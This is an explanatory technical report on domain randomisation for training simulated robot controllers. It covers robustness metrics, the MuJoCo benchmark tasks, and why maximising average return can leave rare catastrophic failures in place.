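# Domain randomisation as a robustness baseline for reinforcement learning: strong average performance and failures on unstable tasks

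## Simulated robots, policies and ways to score robustness

Domain randomisation (DR) is a method of training robot controllers in simulation. A simulator needs values for physical quantities such as the mass of each body part and the friction of the floor, and these never quite match the real robot. DR picks new random values for every practice run and trains a single controller across all the runs. Researchers use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods of handling this mismatch.

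The mismatch can come from wear, replacement parts of a different weight, or errors in the estimates (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022, *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*). One of the paper's examples is a manufacturer that makes robot arms that differ slightly from one another and wants one controller for all of them. Each arm's properties are fixed, but the controller does not know them. The controller's score depends on how one combines its results on the easy and hard arms.

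### Policies, returns and critics

Reinforcement learning finds a controller, called a *policy* and written $\pi$, by trial and error. At each time step the policy takes the *state* of the system as input, which for a robot is mostly the positions and velocities of its parts, and outputs an *action*, such as the torque at each joint. The simulator then computes the next state and a number called the *reward*, which is high when the robot does what its designers want. In the experiments discussed here, the policy is a neural network whose only input is the current state. An *episode* is one run from a starting pose to a stopping point, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

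During training, most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust methods, sets $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The scores researchers report afterwards are undiscounted sums. The choice to sum rewards can affect which policy scores best. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy environment in which the sum, mean and maximum of the same rewards favour different policies. Researchers face a similar choice when they combine one policy's scores across many environments.

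To improve a policy, the algorithm needs some estimate of which actions would have been better. The *critic* provides it. Written $Q(s,a)$, it is a second network that estimates the discounted return to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, if the policy takes over from there. It learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), many of them left over from earlier versions of the policy. For each transition the algorithm computes a target,

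$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

which is the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate of everything that follows, and nudges the critic towards it. After a fall nothing follows, and the target is $r$ alone. The policy, or "actor", then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

TD3, short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient, is the actor-critic algorithm on which the main methods in this field build. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) designed it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* to fix problems in an earlier algorithm, DDPG. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two: critics overestimate the value of actions, and policies settle on narrow peaks in the critic's estimates. *HypEMBER* (2026) notes that errors in the critic can spread to the policy, because the actor is trained to maximise the critic's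 estimates. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. It also adds a little clipped noise to the action in the target, which smooths the peaks, and updates the policy once for every two updates of the critics. The benefit of using the lower estimate depends on the robot. In the 2018 paper, removing this step cut the return on a four-legged robot called Ant from 4,185 to 850, but slightly raised the return on a running robot called HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793.

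### One policy, many environments

Let $\omega$ stand for the environment parameters, such as floor friction and torso mass, and let $\Omega$ be the uncertainty set, the range of values the policy has to handle. Each $\omega$ defines one environment. All the environments share the same states and actions, but the next state also depends on $\omega$, since the same push moves a heavy robot less than a light one. Tanabe and colleagues keep $\omega$ constant within an episode, let it change between episodes, and never give its value to the policy.

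Write $J(\pi,\omega)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ at $\omega$:

$$J(\pi,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \omega \right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and the expectation accounts for slight variation in starting poses. A policy therefore has a curve of returns over $\Omega$, and there are several ways to reduce that curve to one number.

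*Nominal performance* is the return in the nominal environment, the simulator with its default values $\omega_0$:

$$J_{\text{nom}}(\pi) = J(\pi,\omega_0).$$

*Average performance* gives every part of the range equal weight:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{U}(\Omega)}\left[J(\pi,\omega)\right].$$

*Worst-case performance* looks only at the parameter value where the policy does worst:

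$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\omega\in\Omega} J(\pi,\omega).$$

*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the mean return over the worst stated fraction $\alpha$ of environments. If $J_{(1)} \le J_{(2)} \le \dots \le J_{(K)}$ are the returns on $K$ environments in rising order, and $m = \alpha K$ is a whole number, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_{(i)}.$$

CVaR equals the average at $\alpha = 1$ and the worst case at $\alpha = 1/K$, and intermediate values of $\alpha$ give scores between the two.

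An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. Suppose a hopping robot has a default floor friction of 1.0, and one policy earns the following returns at five friction values:

| Friction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 300 | 3,100 | 3,500 | 3,300 | 2,800 |

Its nominal performance is 3,500. The average is 13,000 / 5 = 2,600. CVaR at 40% is the mean of the two worst environments, (300 + 2,800) / 2 = 1,550, and the worst case is 300.

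In practice, evaluations use a grid of parameter values instead of the continuous range. Tanabe and colleagues take ten equally spaced values for each parameter, which makes 10, 100 or 1,000 environments for one, two or three parameters, and run 30 episodes in each. Their worst-case score is the lowest mean across these environments, not the worst single episode. Ten points on a friction range from 0.1 to 3.0 are about 0.32 apart, so the grid could miss a narrower band of failures between two of them. Zouitine and colleagues also use a uniform grid.

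The uncertainty set does not always include the nominal environment. For Hopper, the one-legged robot in these benchmarks, Zouitine and colleagues list a default torso mass of 3.53 but test masses only up to 3.0. A policy could therefore perform very well at Hopper's default settings without this showing in its average score.

### The six simulated robots

Most of the evidence on DR in these benchmarks comes from six tasks that run on the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). The tasks come from Gymnasium, a Farama Foundation software library. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library as a common interface between environments and training algorithms, with a set of ready-made environments. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps in all six tasks. For this report, the main difference between the tasks is what happens when the robot falls over.

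The simplest simulated robot is a pole balanced on a cart. In the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, the policy pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright, so the return is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000.

Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and the policy sets the torque at its three hinges. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, each time step earns 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed of the torso in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Walker has a second thigh, leg and foot, for a total of seven body parts and six hinges. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, its reward has the same three terms and weights.

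Ant is a three-dimensional robot with four legs and eight hinges. It also receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays within its height limits, plus a reward for forward speed. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* subtracts 0.5 times the sum of the squared torques, a far larger penalty than Hopper's, and a further penalty for large contact forces. The penalties for thrashing about on the spot can therefore exceed the rewards, making the return negative.

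The other two robots have no such limits. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with nine body parts and six driven joints. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* rewards forward speed and subtracts 0.1 times the squared torques, with no reward for being upright. HumanoidStandup starts with a human-shaped robot lying on the floor, and the policy controls 17 torques. In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, the reward at each step is the height of the torso divided by a short time interval, plus 1, minus penalties for torque and impact. Dividing by such a short interval makes the rewards large, and returns of around 100,000 are normal on this task.

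The next table gives the termination rules in the current version of the tasks and the returns that Fujimoto and colleagues obtained from TD3 after a million training steps on an early version with default parameters.

| Task | What ends an episode before step 1,000 | TD3 return |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole more than 0.2 radians from vertical | 1,000 |
| Hopper | Torso height at or below 0.7 m, or torso angle outside (−0.2, 0.2) radians | 3,564 |
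| Walker | Torso height outside (0.8, 2.0) m, or torso angle outside (−1, 1) radians | 4,683 |
| Ant | Torso height outside [0.2, 1.0] m | 4,372 |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing | 9,637 |
| HumanoidStandup | Nothing | Not tested |

Hopper starts with its torso at 1.25 m and has no upper height limit. Its episode also ends if any other state variable leaves the range from −100 to 100. The strictest limit is on its angle, which allows a lean of about 11 degrees either way, compared with about 57 for Walker. Ant has no tilt limit.

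Robustness benchmarks add a number to a robot's name to show how many parameters vary. Zouitine and colleagues, like Tanabe and colleagues before them, vary only friction in Hopper 1, friction and torso mass in Hopper 2, and friction, torso mass and thigh mass in Hopper 3.

Raw returns are useful for comparing methods within one paper but unreliable for comparing results between papers, because the tasks have changed. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that version 5 raised the friction of Walker's right foot from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left, and corrected a contact penalty that had always been zero. Zouitine and colleagues used a version of Ant whose state has 27 numbers, compared with 105 in version 5, so their results come from an earlier setup. The robots date from about 2012, and the Farama Foundation calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots.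 It also lists TD3 among the algorithms that can solve even the hardest of these tasks. The tasks are therefore no longer difficult for a good algorithm at default settings, though changing the parameters makes them hard again.

### What counts as a catastrophic failure

On Hopper, nearly all of the policy's reward depends on staying upright, because a fall ends the episode (*early termination*) and the policy gets no reward from later steps. Of TD3's 3,564 points, 1,000 come from the upright reward and the torque penalty subtracts at most 3, so about 2,560 come from forward motion, at an average speed of about 2.6 metres per second. A policy that moved at the same speed but fell at step 100, less than one second into the run, would score about 356 points.

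From here on, a *catastrophic failure* means that at some parameter values the robot falls early and earns a small fraction of its usual return. DR policies fail this way, for example, on InvertedPendulum 2, where the masses of the pole and the cart both vary. The DR policies that Tanabe and colleagues trained kept the pole up for an average of 918 out of 1,000 steps across the grid, but for only 57 steps at the worst grid point.

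HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup policies cannot fail this way because falling does not end their episodes. A HalfCheetah policy that stumbles can recover and earn reward for the rest of the run, so a low return means slow or backward running over the full 1,000 steps. An Ant policy can score poorly either because its episode ends early or because it moves badly throughout a longer one. A strongly negative Ant return suggests that the robot stayed within its height limits for some time while spending torque or moving backwards, since an episode that ends almost immediately leaves little time for negative rewards to accumulate.

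## How domain randomisation trains a policy

DR uses an ordinary reinforcement learning program, except that it draws parameters at random at the start of each episode. The policy, the critics and their updates stay the same.

### The training loop

With TD3 as the learning algorithm, the program looks like this:

```
choose the parameters to vary and their ranges Ω
create a policy π, two critics and an empty replay buffer

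repeat until the training steps run out:
    draw ω uniformly from Ω
    set the simulator's parameters to ω and reset the robot
    repeat until the robot falls or time runs out:
        a = π(s) + exploration noise
        apply a, then read the reward r and next state s'
        store (s, a, r, s', fell or not) in the buffer
        take a random batch from the buffer
        update both critics
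        on every second step, update the policy
```

In Hopper 2, for example, floor friction and torso mass vary. The first episode might have a randomly drawn friction of 0.4 and mass of 2.8, and the robot might fall after 60 steps, leaving 60 transitions in the buffer. The second might have a friction of 1.9 and a mass of 1.2. After a few hundred episodes, the buffer holds transitions from a few hundred different Hoppers, and each batch contains transitions from many of them.

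Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the objective for any distribution $p$ of parameters. In the notation used here it is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\omega)\right].$$

In plain DR, $p$ stays fixed throughout training, regardless of how well the policy does at particular values of $\omega$. If $p$ is uniform over $\Omega$, the objective is the average performance $J_{\text{avg}}$, except that training discounts future rewards. Each episode gives one sample of this expectation, which the program never calculates directly, and over many episodes the updates push the policy towards a higher average.

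With episodes of at most 1,000 steps, a million training steps contain at least 1,000 draws of $\omega$. That is plenty for one parameter, but for three it could average as little as one draw per point on the 1,000-point grid that Tanabe and colleagues use for testing, so the policy has to generalise between the values it was trained on.

Drawing environments uniformly also fills the buffer unevenly, because longer episodes add more transitions. An episode that ends after 50 steps adds 50 transitions, and a full episode adds 1,000. If half the draws lead to falls at step 50 and the other half to full episodes, the environments with falls supply less than 5% of the data. The learner therefore has the least data from the environments where the policy fails soonest.

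### Choosing and drawing the parameters

Some parameters aren't worth varying, such as the mass of an idealised rolling ball, which has no effect on its motion. The length of a pendulum, however, matters a great deal to a policy that has to balance it. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of essential parameters, partly because the computation needed to estimate performance over the whole range grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

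Every draw also has to describe a robot that could exist, so its mass must be positive. One way to ensure this is to draw the logarithm of the mass and then take the exponential. Even a positive mass can make the simulator's equations numerically unstable if it is very low.

Even with sensible ranges, the distribution may not be what the engineers intended. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, found an example in Isaac Lab, a widely used framework for training simulated robots. Static friction, which resists the start of a slide, can't be lower than dynamic friction, which acts during the slide. Isaac Lab's default method draws the two separately, then lowers the dynamic value to match the static one if it came out higher. When both have the same range, here 0.5 to 1.2, half of the simulated floors end up with identical static and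 dynamic friction. The team fixed this by drawing the dynamic value first and then drawing the static value from the part of the range above it.

Drawing the simulation parameters once per episode is the most common schedule, although Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every time step would make the data much noisier and usually require rebuilding the simulation each time. It can also produce impossible motion. For example, if the cubes in a stack changed size mid-episode, they would overlap or lose contact.

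Some teams draw new values less often. Jenelten and colleagues simulate 4,096 robots in parallel and set each one's mass and friction when the program starts, so each copy keeps its values throughout training. The policy then trains on a fixed sample of the range and may do better on that sample than on new draws. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure of this gap, the simulation optimisation bias, which shrinks on average as the number of sampled environments grows. With thousands of copies and only a few parameters, the bias is probably small.

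Other methods adapt the ranges as training proceeds, but plain DR keeps them as the engineers set them.

### What the policy and critic receive

In the plain version, neither the policy nor the critic receives $\omega$. The policy is *memoryless*, meaning that its only input is the current state. The buffer doesn't record which environment a transition came from, so the critic has to fit one estimate to all the environments.

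An invented example shows the effect. A Hopper is leaning forward, and the policy can make a strong push or a gentle one. Half of the stored transitions from this state come from a floor with good grip and half from a slippery one. These are the returns that follow:

| | Good grip | Slippery | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong push | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Gentle push | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Minimising squared error brings the critic's estimate for the strong push to the mean, 100, which is wrong for both floors. The policy then shifts towards the strong push because the critic's estimate for it is higher.

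More generally, let $b(\omega \mid s,a)$ be the share of the stored transitions at state $s$ and action $a$ that come from environment $\omega$. A critic that fits its targets perfectly satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim b(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\right].$$

The term $Q(s',\pi(s'))$ is an average over environments, so the target for a transition on the slippery floor is based on a mixture of floors from the next step onwards. In effect, the critic estimates returns in a simulator that redraws $\omega$ at every step, although the real program holds it constant for the episode. The weights $b$ also differ from the uniform distribution, because the policy reaches a given state more often in some environments than in others and some episodes last longer.

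Researchers can change what either network receives:

| Version | Policy receives | Critic receives | Needs $\omega$ on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DR | State | State, action | No |
| Policy with parameters | State, $\omega$ | State, action, $\omega$ | Yes, or an estimate of it |
| Policy with history | Recent states and actions | The same history, action | No |
| Critic with parameters | State | State, action, $\omega$ | No |

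A policy that receives $\omega$ can push hard on the floor with good grip and gently on the slippery one, for an average of (200 + 80) / 2 = 140 instead of 100. But someone has to measure the friction before the robot can use the policy.

A policy that receives a history of observations and actions can sometimes infer the same information. Suppose a cart of unknown mass receives a push of 10 newtons for 0.1 seconds. If its speed rises by 0.5 metres per second, its mass is 2 kg, and if it rises by 0.25, its mass is 4 kg. The policy needs the previous speed and the push as well as the current speed to distinguish the two carts. Researchers call this *implicit* identification of the environment because the network needn't calculate the mass explicitly. Training only has to link each pattern of pushes and responses to the actions that earn more reward.

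However, the policy can infer a property such as friction only if the history contains evidence of it. A foot that never slips may move the same way at a friction of 0.8 as at 1.2, so the policy may detect a slippery floor only when the robot starts to slide. At the start of an episode, there is no history. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) points out that a policy that uses history also needs varied training environments. If every simulated cart had the same mass, the policy would not learn to respond to differences in mass.

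If only the critic receives $\omega$, the real robot doesn't need it, because the critic is used only during training. In the example, the critic could learn all four returns correctly, but the policy would still have to choose one action for both floors, and the strong push would still have the higher average return. Better estimates can make learning more accurate or more stable, but a memoryless policy still can't act differently in two environments when the state looks the same. A later section covers the measured gains from parameters and history.

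### From camera images to humanoid robots

Randomised simulation is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method, published in 1949, which computes results from repeated random samples. They credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, in 1995. Jakobi's team added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors during training. Recent methods differ mainly in changing the simulator's parameters directly.

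The first well-known results of this kind were about images. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) credits Tobin and colleagues, along with Sadeghi and Levine, with showing in 2017 that a system trained on randomised simulated images could work in the real world without training on real ones. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended the idea to dynamics, the properties such as mass that determine how a robot moves. Their task, as Xie and colleagues describe it, was pushing with a robot arm. The benchmarks in this report randomise dynamics only.

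Robotics teams now use DR routinely, usually with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) instead of TD3. PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy, uses it for a few small updates and then discards it, so there is no replay buffer. The rest of the loop is the same, and PPO's critic also averages over environments unless it receives extra information.

The next table compares the ranges used for the bicycle robot with those from two recent projects on humanoid robots. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to walk in a human style on three robots, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 and Unitree's smaller G1. *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to cross slopes, stairs and stepping stones using depth cameras.

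| | Zhang, Kang and colleagues, G1 | Zhang, Kang and colleagues, Atlas R1 | Zhang, Seo and colleagues, G1 | Jenelten and colleagues, bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Static 0.6–1.3, dynamic 0.5–0.9 | Static 0.6–1.0, dynamic 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–1.25 | Static and dynamic 0.5–1.2 |
| Mass | 90–115% of default | Torso ±8 kg | Links 90–120% of default, base −1 to +3 kg | 90–110% of default |
| Shift in centre of mass | ±2.5 cm forwards, ±5 cm sideways and vertically | ±10 cm | ±2.5 cm forwards, ±5 cm sideways and vertically | ±3 cm |
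| Random pushes | Up to 0.3 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s | Not listed | Up to 0.6 m/s |
| Control delay | Not listed | Not listed | 0–20 ms | Not listed |

The ranges for *RPL* come from a second stage of training, in which one policy learns to imitate several expert policies. This stage averages an imitation error, rather than a return, over the randomised environments.

These ranges are narrow compared with those in the simulated benchmarks. The highest friction in each is at most 2.5 times the lowest, whereas the friction range of 0.1 to 3.0 that Tanabe and colleagues use spans a factor of 30. Robotics teams use DR to cover the errors in a simulator they have already matched to a particular machine. In the benchmarks, one policy must control robots that differ far more, so success with DR on hardware is weak evidence that it can cover a benchmark's full range.

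Teams often adjust the randomisation after watching a robot fail. When Zhang, Kang and colleagues first ran their policy on the real G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff and it often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle, a problem that had not mattered in simulation. They then added random bumps and dips of up to 2.5 cm to the simulated floor, starting halfway through the first stage of training so that the policy could first learn the style of walking on flat ground.

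All three projects depart slightly from plain DR. In *RPL*, the policy receives the last five sets of joint and body readings and its last five actions, which gives it some ability to identify the environment. In the other two projects, the policy's only history is its previous action. All three projects also give the critic information that the policy lacks, such as the true speed of the bicycle or the contact forces on a humanoid's feet. For the bicycle and *HuMBLE*, this information doesn't include the randomised masses or friction values, so those critics still have to average over them.

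### Does a real robot need randomised training?

Jenelten and colleagues tested domain randomisation on their bicycle robot, which has to keep balancing itself. They trained one policy with randomisation and one without, each for 3,000 updates. They then switched all randomisation off and ran both policies on simulated mountain bike trails at five levels of difficulty, with 4,000 simulated robots at each level.

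| | With randomisation | Without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, easiest level | 94% | 95% |
| Survival, hardest level | 78% | 88% |
| Speed, easiest level | 2.74 m/s | 2.41 m/s |
| Speed, hardest level | 2.67 m/s | 2.68 m/s |

In simulation at the default settings, the policy trained without randomisation survived more often than the one trained with it at all five levels, though it was slightly slower on average, at about 2.6 metres per second against 2.7. These results did not predict the failure on the physical robot, where policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. A policy trained for longer, with randomisation, took the robot along a kilometre-long trail in Zurich over six runs.

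The experiment doesn't show which part of the randomisation mattered, because the team removed the sensor noise and random pushes along with the variation in mass and friction. Since the symptom was vibration, the missing sensor noise is at least as plausible a cause as the fixed masses. Each policy also came from a single training run.

Xie and colleagues had found the opposite on Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree. They trained policies to trot and to pace (moving both legs on one side together) with every parameter at its default value, and the policies worked on the real robot without adaptation. Policies that other researchers had trained earlier for similar gaits on the same robot had failed to transfer directly.

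Their explanation is that the policies already tolerated larger errors than the simulator contained. In simulation, both gaits stayed balanced with a control delay of up to about 17 milliseconds, while the real delay was typically under 4 milliseconds. The trotting policy could carry about 9 kg of extra mass in simulation and 10 kg on the real robot, whereas the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value. The pacing policy could carry 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg on the real robot, which was still more than the likely error in the body's mass. The test was lenient, since a policy passed if the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed.

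The team then deliberately made the policies worse by removing the estimate of body velocity from the pacing policy's input and making the motor controllers four times as stiff for trotting. Both changes caused failures on the real robot, and randomising mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay did not fix them. A pacing robot is hard to keep upright without an estimate of how fast it is drifting sideways, and more variety in training doesn't supply that estimate.

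Randomisation also worsened some results. For the pacing policies without velocity, it raised the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but cut the extra load they could carry from 18 kg to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomised parameters. With the original design, it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Randomising only the delay worked better, and a policy trained this way with delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32.

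The two studies are compatible. If a policy can already tolerate more error than the simulator introduces, as on Laikago, randomisation can make the policy slower for little benefit. The bicycle's policy evidently could not tolerate that much error. Neither study shows how much the difference in the robots' stability contributed to the different results, because the robots also differed in other ways, as did the controllers and forms of randomisation.

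### DR with other learning algorithms

Since robotics teams mostly use PPO and the robustness benchmarks mostly use TD3, it matters whether the effect of DR depends on the algorithm. Hamed and colleagues compared PPO, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and TD-MPC2. SAC, like TD3, learns from a replay buffer, while TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. They trained each algorithm on 18 simulated control tasks, without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. They varied mass by 15% either way in the narrowest range and from 50% to 180% of the default in the widest. They also varied damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's parts.

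The policies were tested on 15 environments close to the default settings and 15 further away. Domain randomisation could help all three algorithms, and none had a consistent advantage over the others. For example, randomisation substantially improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks, but wider randomisation ranges lowered the scores of several combinations of algorithm and task.

Wider training ranges didn't reliably help, even on the more distant test environments. The two widest covered all of these environments but often did no better than the narrower ones. On the finger-spin task, the narrowest range gave strong results although every distant test environment lay outside it. A wider range gives the policy more kinds of environment to learn but less data from each. The study reports only the best of several training runs for each setting, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary run would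 do as well.

PPO seems to be popular in robotics more for its speed than for any special suitability for DR. It needed more simulated steps than SAC and TD-MPC2, but it ran 2,048 simulations in parallel and often reached a good policy sooner. The other two ran one simulation each, as is standard for them, so the difference in training time partly reflects the choice of setup.

### Why researchers use DR as a baseline

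DR is easy to add to an existing program. It needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, a range for each parameter and a few lines of code to draw new values. It adds no networks or extra updates. Many worst-case methods also train an *adversary*, a component that searches for parameter values where the policy does badly. The adversary has its own settings and can make training less stable.

DR is also a fairer baseline for worst-case methods than TD3 trained only in the nominal environment. A worst-case method trains on many versions of the robot and could beat nominal TD3 because of that variety alone. DR samples from the same uncertainty set without targeting the worst values. If the two methods use the same learning algorithm and number of training steps, a difference in their scores is better evidence of how much searching for hard environments helps.

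## Why maximising the average can leave some environments failing

Suppose 1,000 environments are equally likely and a researcher has two policies to choose from. Policy A earns 3,000 in 990 of them, but in the other 10 the robot falls early and earns 200. Policy B is slightly slower but never falls, and earns 2,900 everywhere.

| | Average | CVaR at 10% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2,972 | 2,720 | 200 |
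| Policy B | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,900 |

Policy A's average is 72 points higher, so it is the better policy under DR's objective. If these are the only two options, further training will not remove the ten failures, because switching to B would lower the average. B ranks first under CVaR at any fraction below 28%.

### The share of failures that the average tolerates

If A fails in a share $p$ of the environments, its average is $3{,}000 - 2{,}800p$. This equals B's 2,900 when

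$$p = \frac{100}{2{,}800} \approx 3.6\%.$$

A therefore has the higher average with up to 35 failing environments in 1,000, and B has it from 36. More generally, let $G$ be A's return where it works, $F$ its return where it fails, and $R$ the return B earns everywhere. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{G-R}{G-F}.$$

The numerator is how far B scores below A in the environments where A works, and the denominator is how much A loses by failing. If B scored only 10 points below A where A works, the threshold would be 0.36%, and A's ten failures would be enough to give B the higher average.

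A third policy that prevented the ten falls without slowing down anywhere would average 3,000 and beat both. But it would beat A by only 28 points, while raising A's return by 1% in the other 990 environments would add 29.7 points to A's average. The objective rewards fixing rare failures, but it can reward a slightly faster stride just as much.

Policies with nearly the same average can also have very different worst cases, and the objective doesn't distinguish between them. This may partly explain why DR's worst-case results depend so much on chance. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports a very large spread in worst-case scores between DR runs that differed only in their random seed. On HalfCheetah with two varying parameters, the normalised worst-case score was 0.66 ± 0.30. Some of that spread could come from runs that also had a poor average.

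### How much a fall can cost

The threshold is as high as 3.6% because A loses only 2,800 points when it falls. On Hopper, the loss can't exceed what the robot would have earned by staying up, even if the same fall would destroy a real machine.

A fall lowers the total reward only if the rewards it cuts off would have been positive. An Ant that is losing points at every step scores higher if the episode ends early. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example of the same problem, in which the best policy enters an unsafe end state to avoid further losses unless the penalty for that state is large enough.

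With discounting, a fall lowers the average even less. Suppose A earns 3 points per step, so its failing episodes last about 67 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a full episode of A's is worth 300 discounted points from the start, a failing one 147, and one of B's episodes 290. The threshold is now $10/153$, or about 6.5%. It is therefore almost twice as high for the discounted average that training maximises as for the undiscounted average that researchers report.

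In classical control, averaging can penalise failures much more heavily. Linear quadratic control concerns systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The cost is the long-run average of the squared state and the squared input. If a controller fails to stabilise such a system, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average cost across systems is then also infinite if the controller fails to stabilise any nonzero share of them. Averaging alone would therefore rule out policy A in this setting. The MuJoCo tasks have no such infinite penalty because the episode stops when the robot falls.

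Engineers can add a penalty $C$ for each fall, which changes the undiscounted threshold to $100/(2{,}800 + C)$:

| Extra penalty for a fall | Failing share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 7,200 | 1.0% |
| 97,200 | 0.1% |

With ten failures in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 7,200, more than twice the return from a full successful episode. With one failure in 1,000, it has to exceed 97,200. Whatever finite penalty is chosen, maximising the average can still favour a policy that fails in a small enough share of cases.

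Much smaller penalties can be enough when there is only one environment. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, model a fall as a trap that costs $C$ at every later step. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps between the moment a fall becomes unavoidable and the fall itself. They prove that, with deterministic physics, the optimal policy always chooses a safe action where one exists if

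$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 4, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, this gives 0.42 per step, equivalent to a single discounted penalty of about 42 points at the time of the fall. The two-policy example needs an equivalent penalty of about 1,700 points. The difference arises mainly because an unsafe action in a single known environment always leads to a fall, whereas A's actions lead to falls in only 1% of environments, so only 1% of the penalty enters the average.

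Thomas, Luo and Ma also tested penalties on Hopper, Ant and a humanoid at their standard settings, after removing the reward for staying upright. Their method, which combines the penalty with a learned model of the robot, led to far fewer falls than several other safe learning methods, with comparable returns. These results support fall penalties at standard settings but do not show how well they work across a wide range of parameters.

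### Rare combinations of parameters

Failures may occur only when several parameters are extreme at once, such as very low friction with a very heavy torso and thigh. In Hopper 3, these three parameters vary independently. Friction falls in the lowest tenth of its range 10% of the time, but it does so while both masses are in the highest tenth of theirs only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. The next table compares A and B again, with A failing only when all three are this extreme.

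| Parameters that vary | Share of draws in the corner | Loss in A's average | Policy with the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 280 | B |
| 2 | 1% | 28 | A |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8 | A |

The returns inside and outside the corner are the same in every row, but the preference changes as soon as a second parameter varies. The worst case stays at 200 in every row. On a test grid with ten values for each of three parameters, the corner is one of 1,000 points, so it determines the worst-case score but has a weight of only one thousandth in the average.

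The policy also gets little training in the corner. If a million training steps include only 1,000 draws, the chance that none of them lands there is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

A three-parameter range has eight corners where every parameter is in its lowest or highest tenth, and together they make up 0.8% of draws. Failures could also fill a whole edge of the range or a band in the middle. If the policy fails whenever friction is in its lowest tenth, it fails on 10% of draws, however many other parameters vary.

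*Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection for robot learning, measured failures of this kind, although it varied starting positions instead of physical parameters. The researchers tested a manipulation policy 50 times from each of 80 combinations of object position and angle. The policy succeeded in all or nearly all trials from most combinations, but failed in most trials from a few. All 300 starting positions in its training data came from a sequence that covers the range evenly, so gaps in coverage don't explain the failures. Because the positions were sampled evenly, most of the data collection effort went to ones the policy could already handle.

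### Failing environments supply less data

Early falls also leave the buffer unbalanced, even when they are uncommon. Suppose 10% of episodes end after 50 steps and the rest last 1,000. Every 100 episodes then produce 500 transitions from failing environments and 90,000 from the others. The failing environments have 10% of the weight in DR's stated objective but supply only $500/90{,}500 \approx 0.55\%$ of the transitions. If the learner samples transitions uniformly from its buffer, a batch of 256 contains about 1.4 from failing environments on average.

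This figure is derived, not measured, and assumes that a single unchanging policy filled the buffer and that episode lengths stayed the same. TD3's buffer also contains episodes from earlier policies, which probably fell in more environments, so the actual share will differ.

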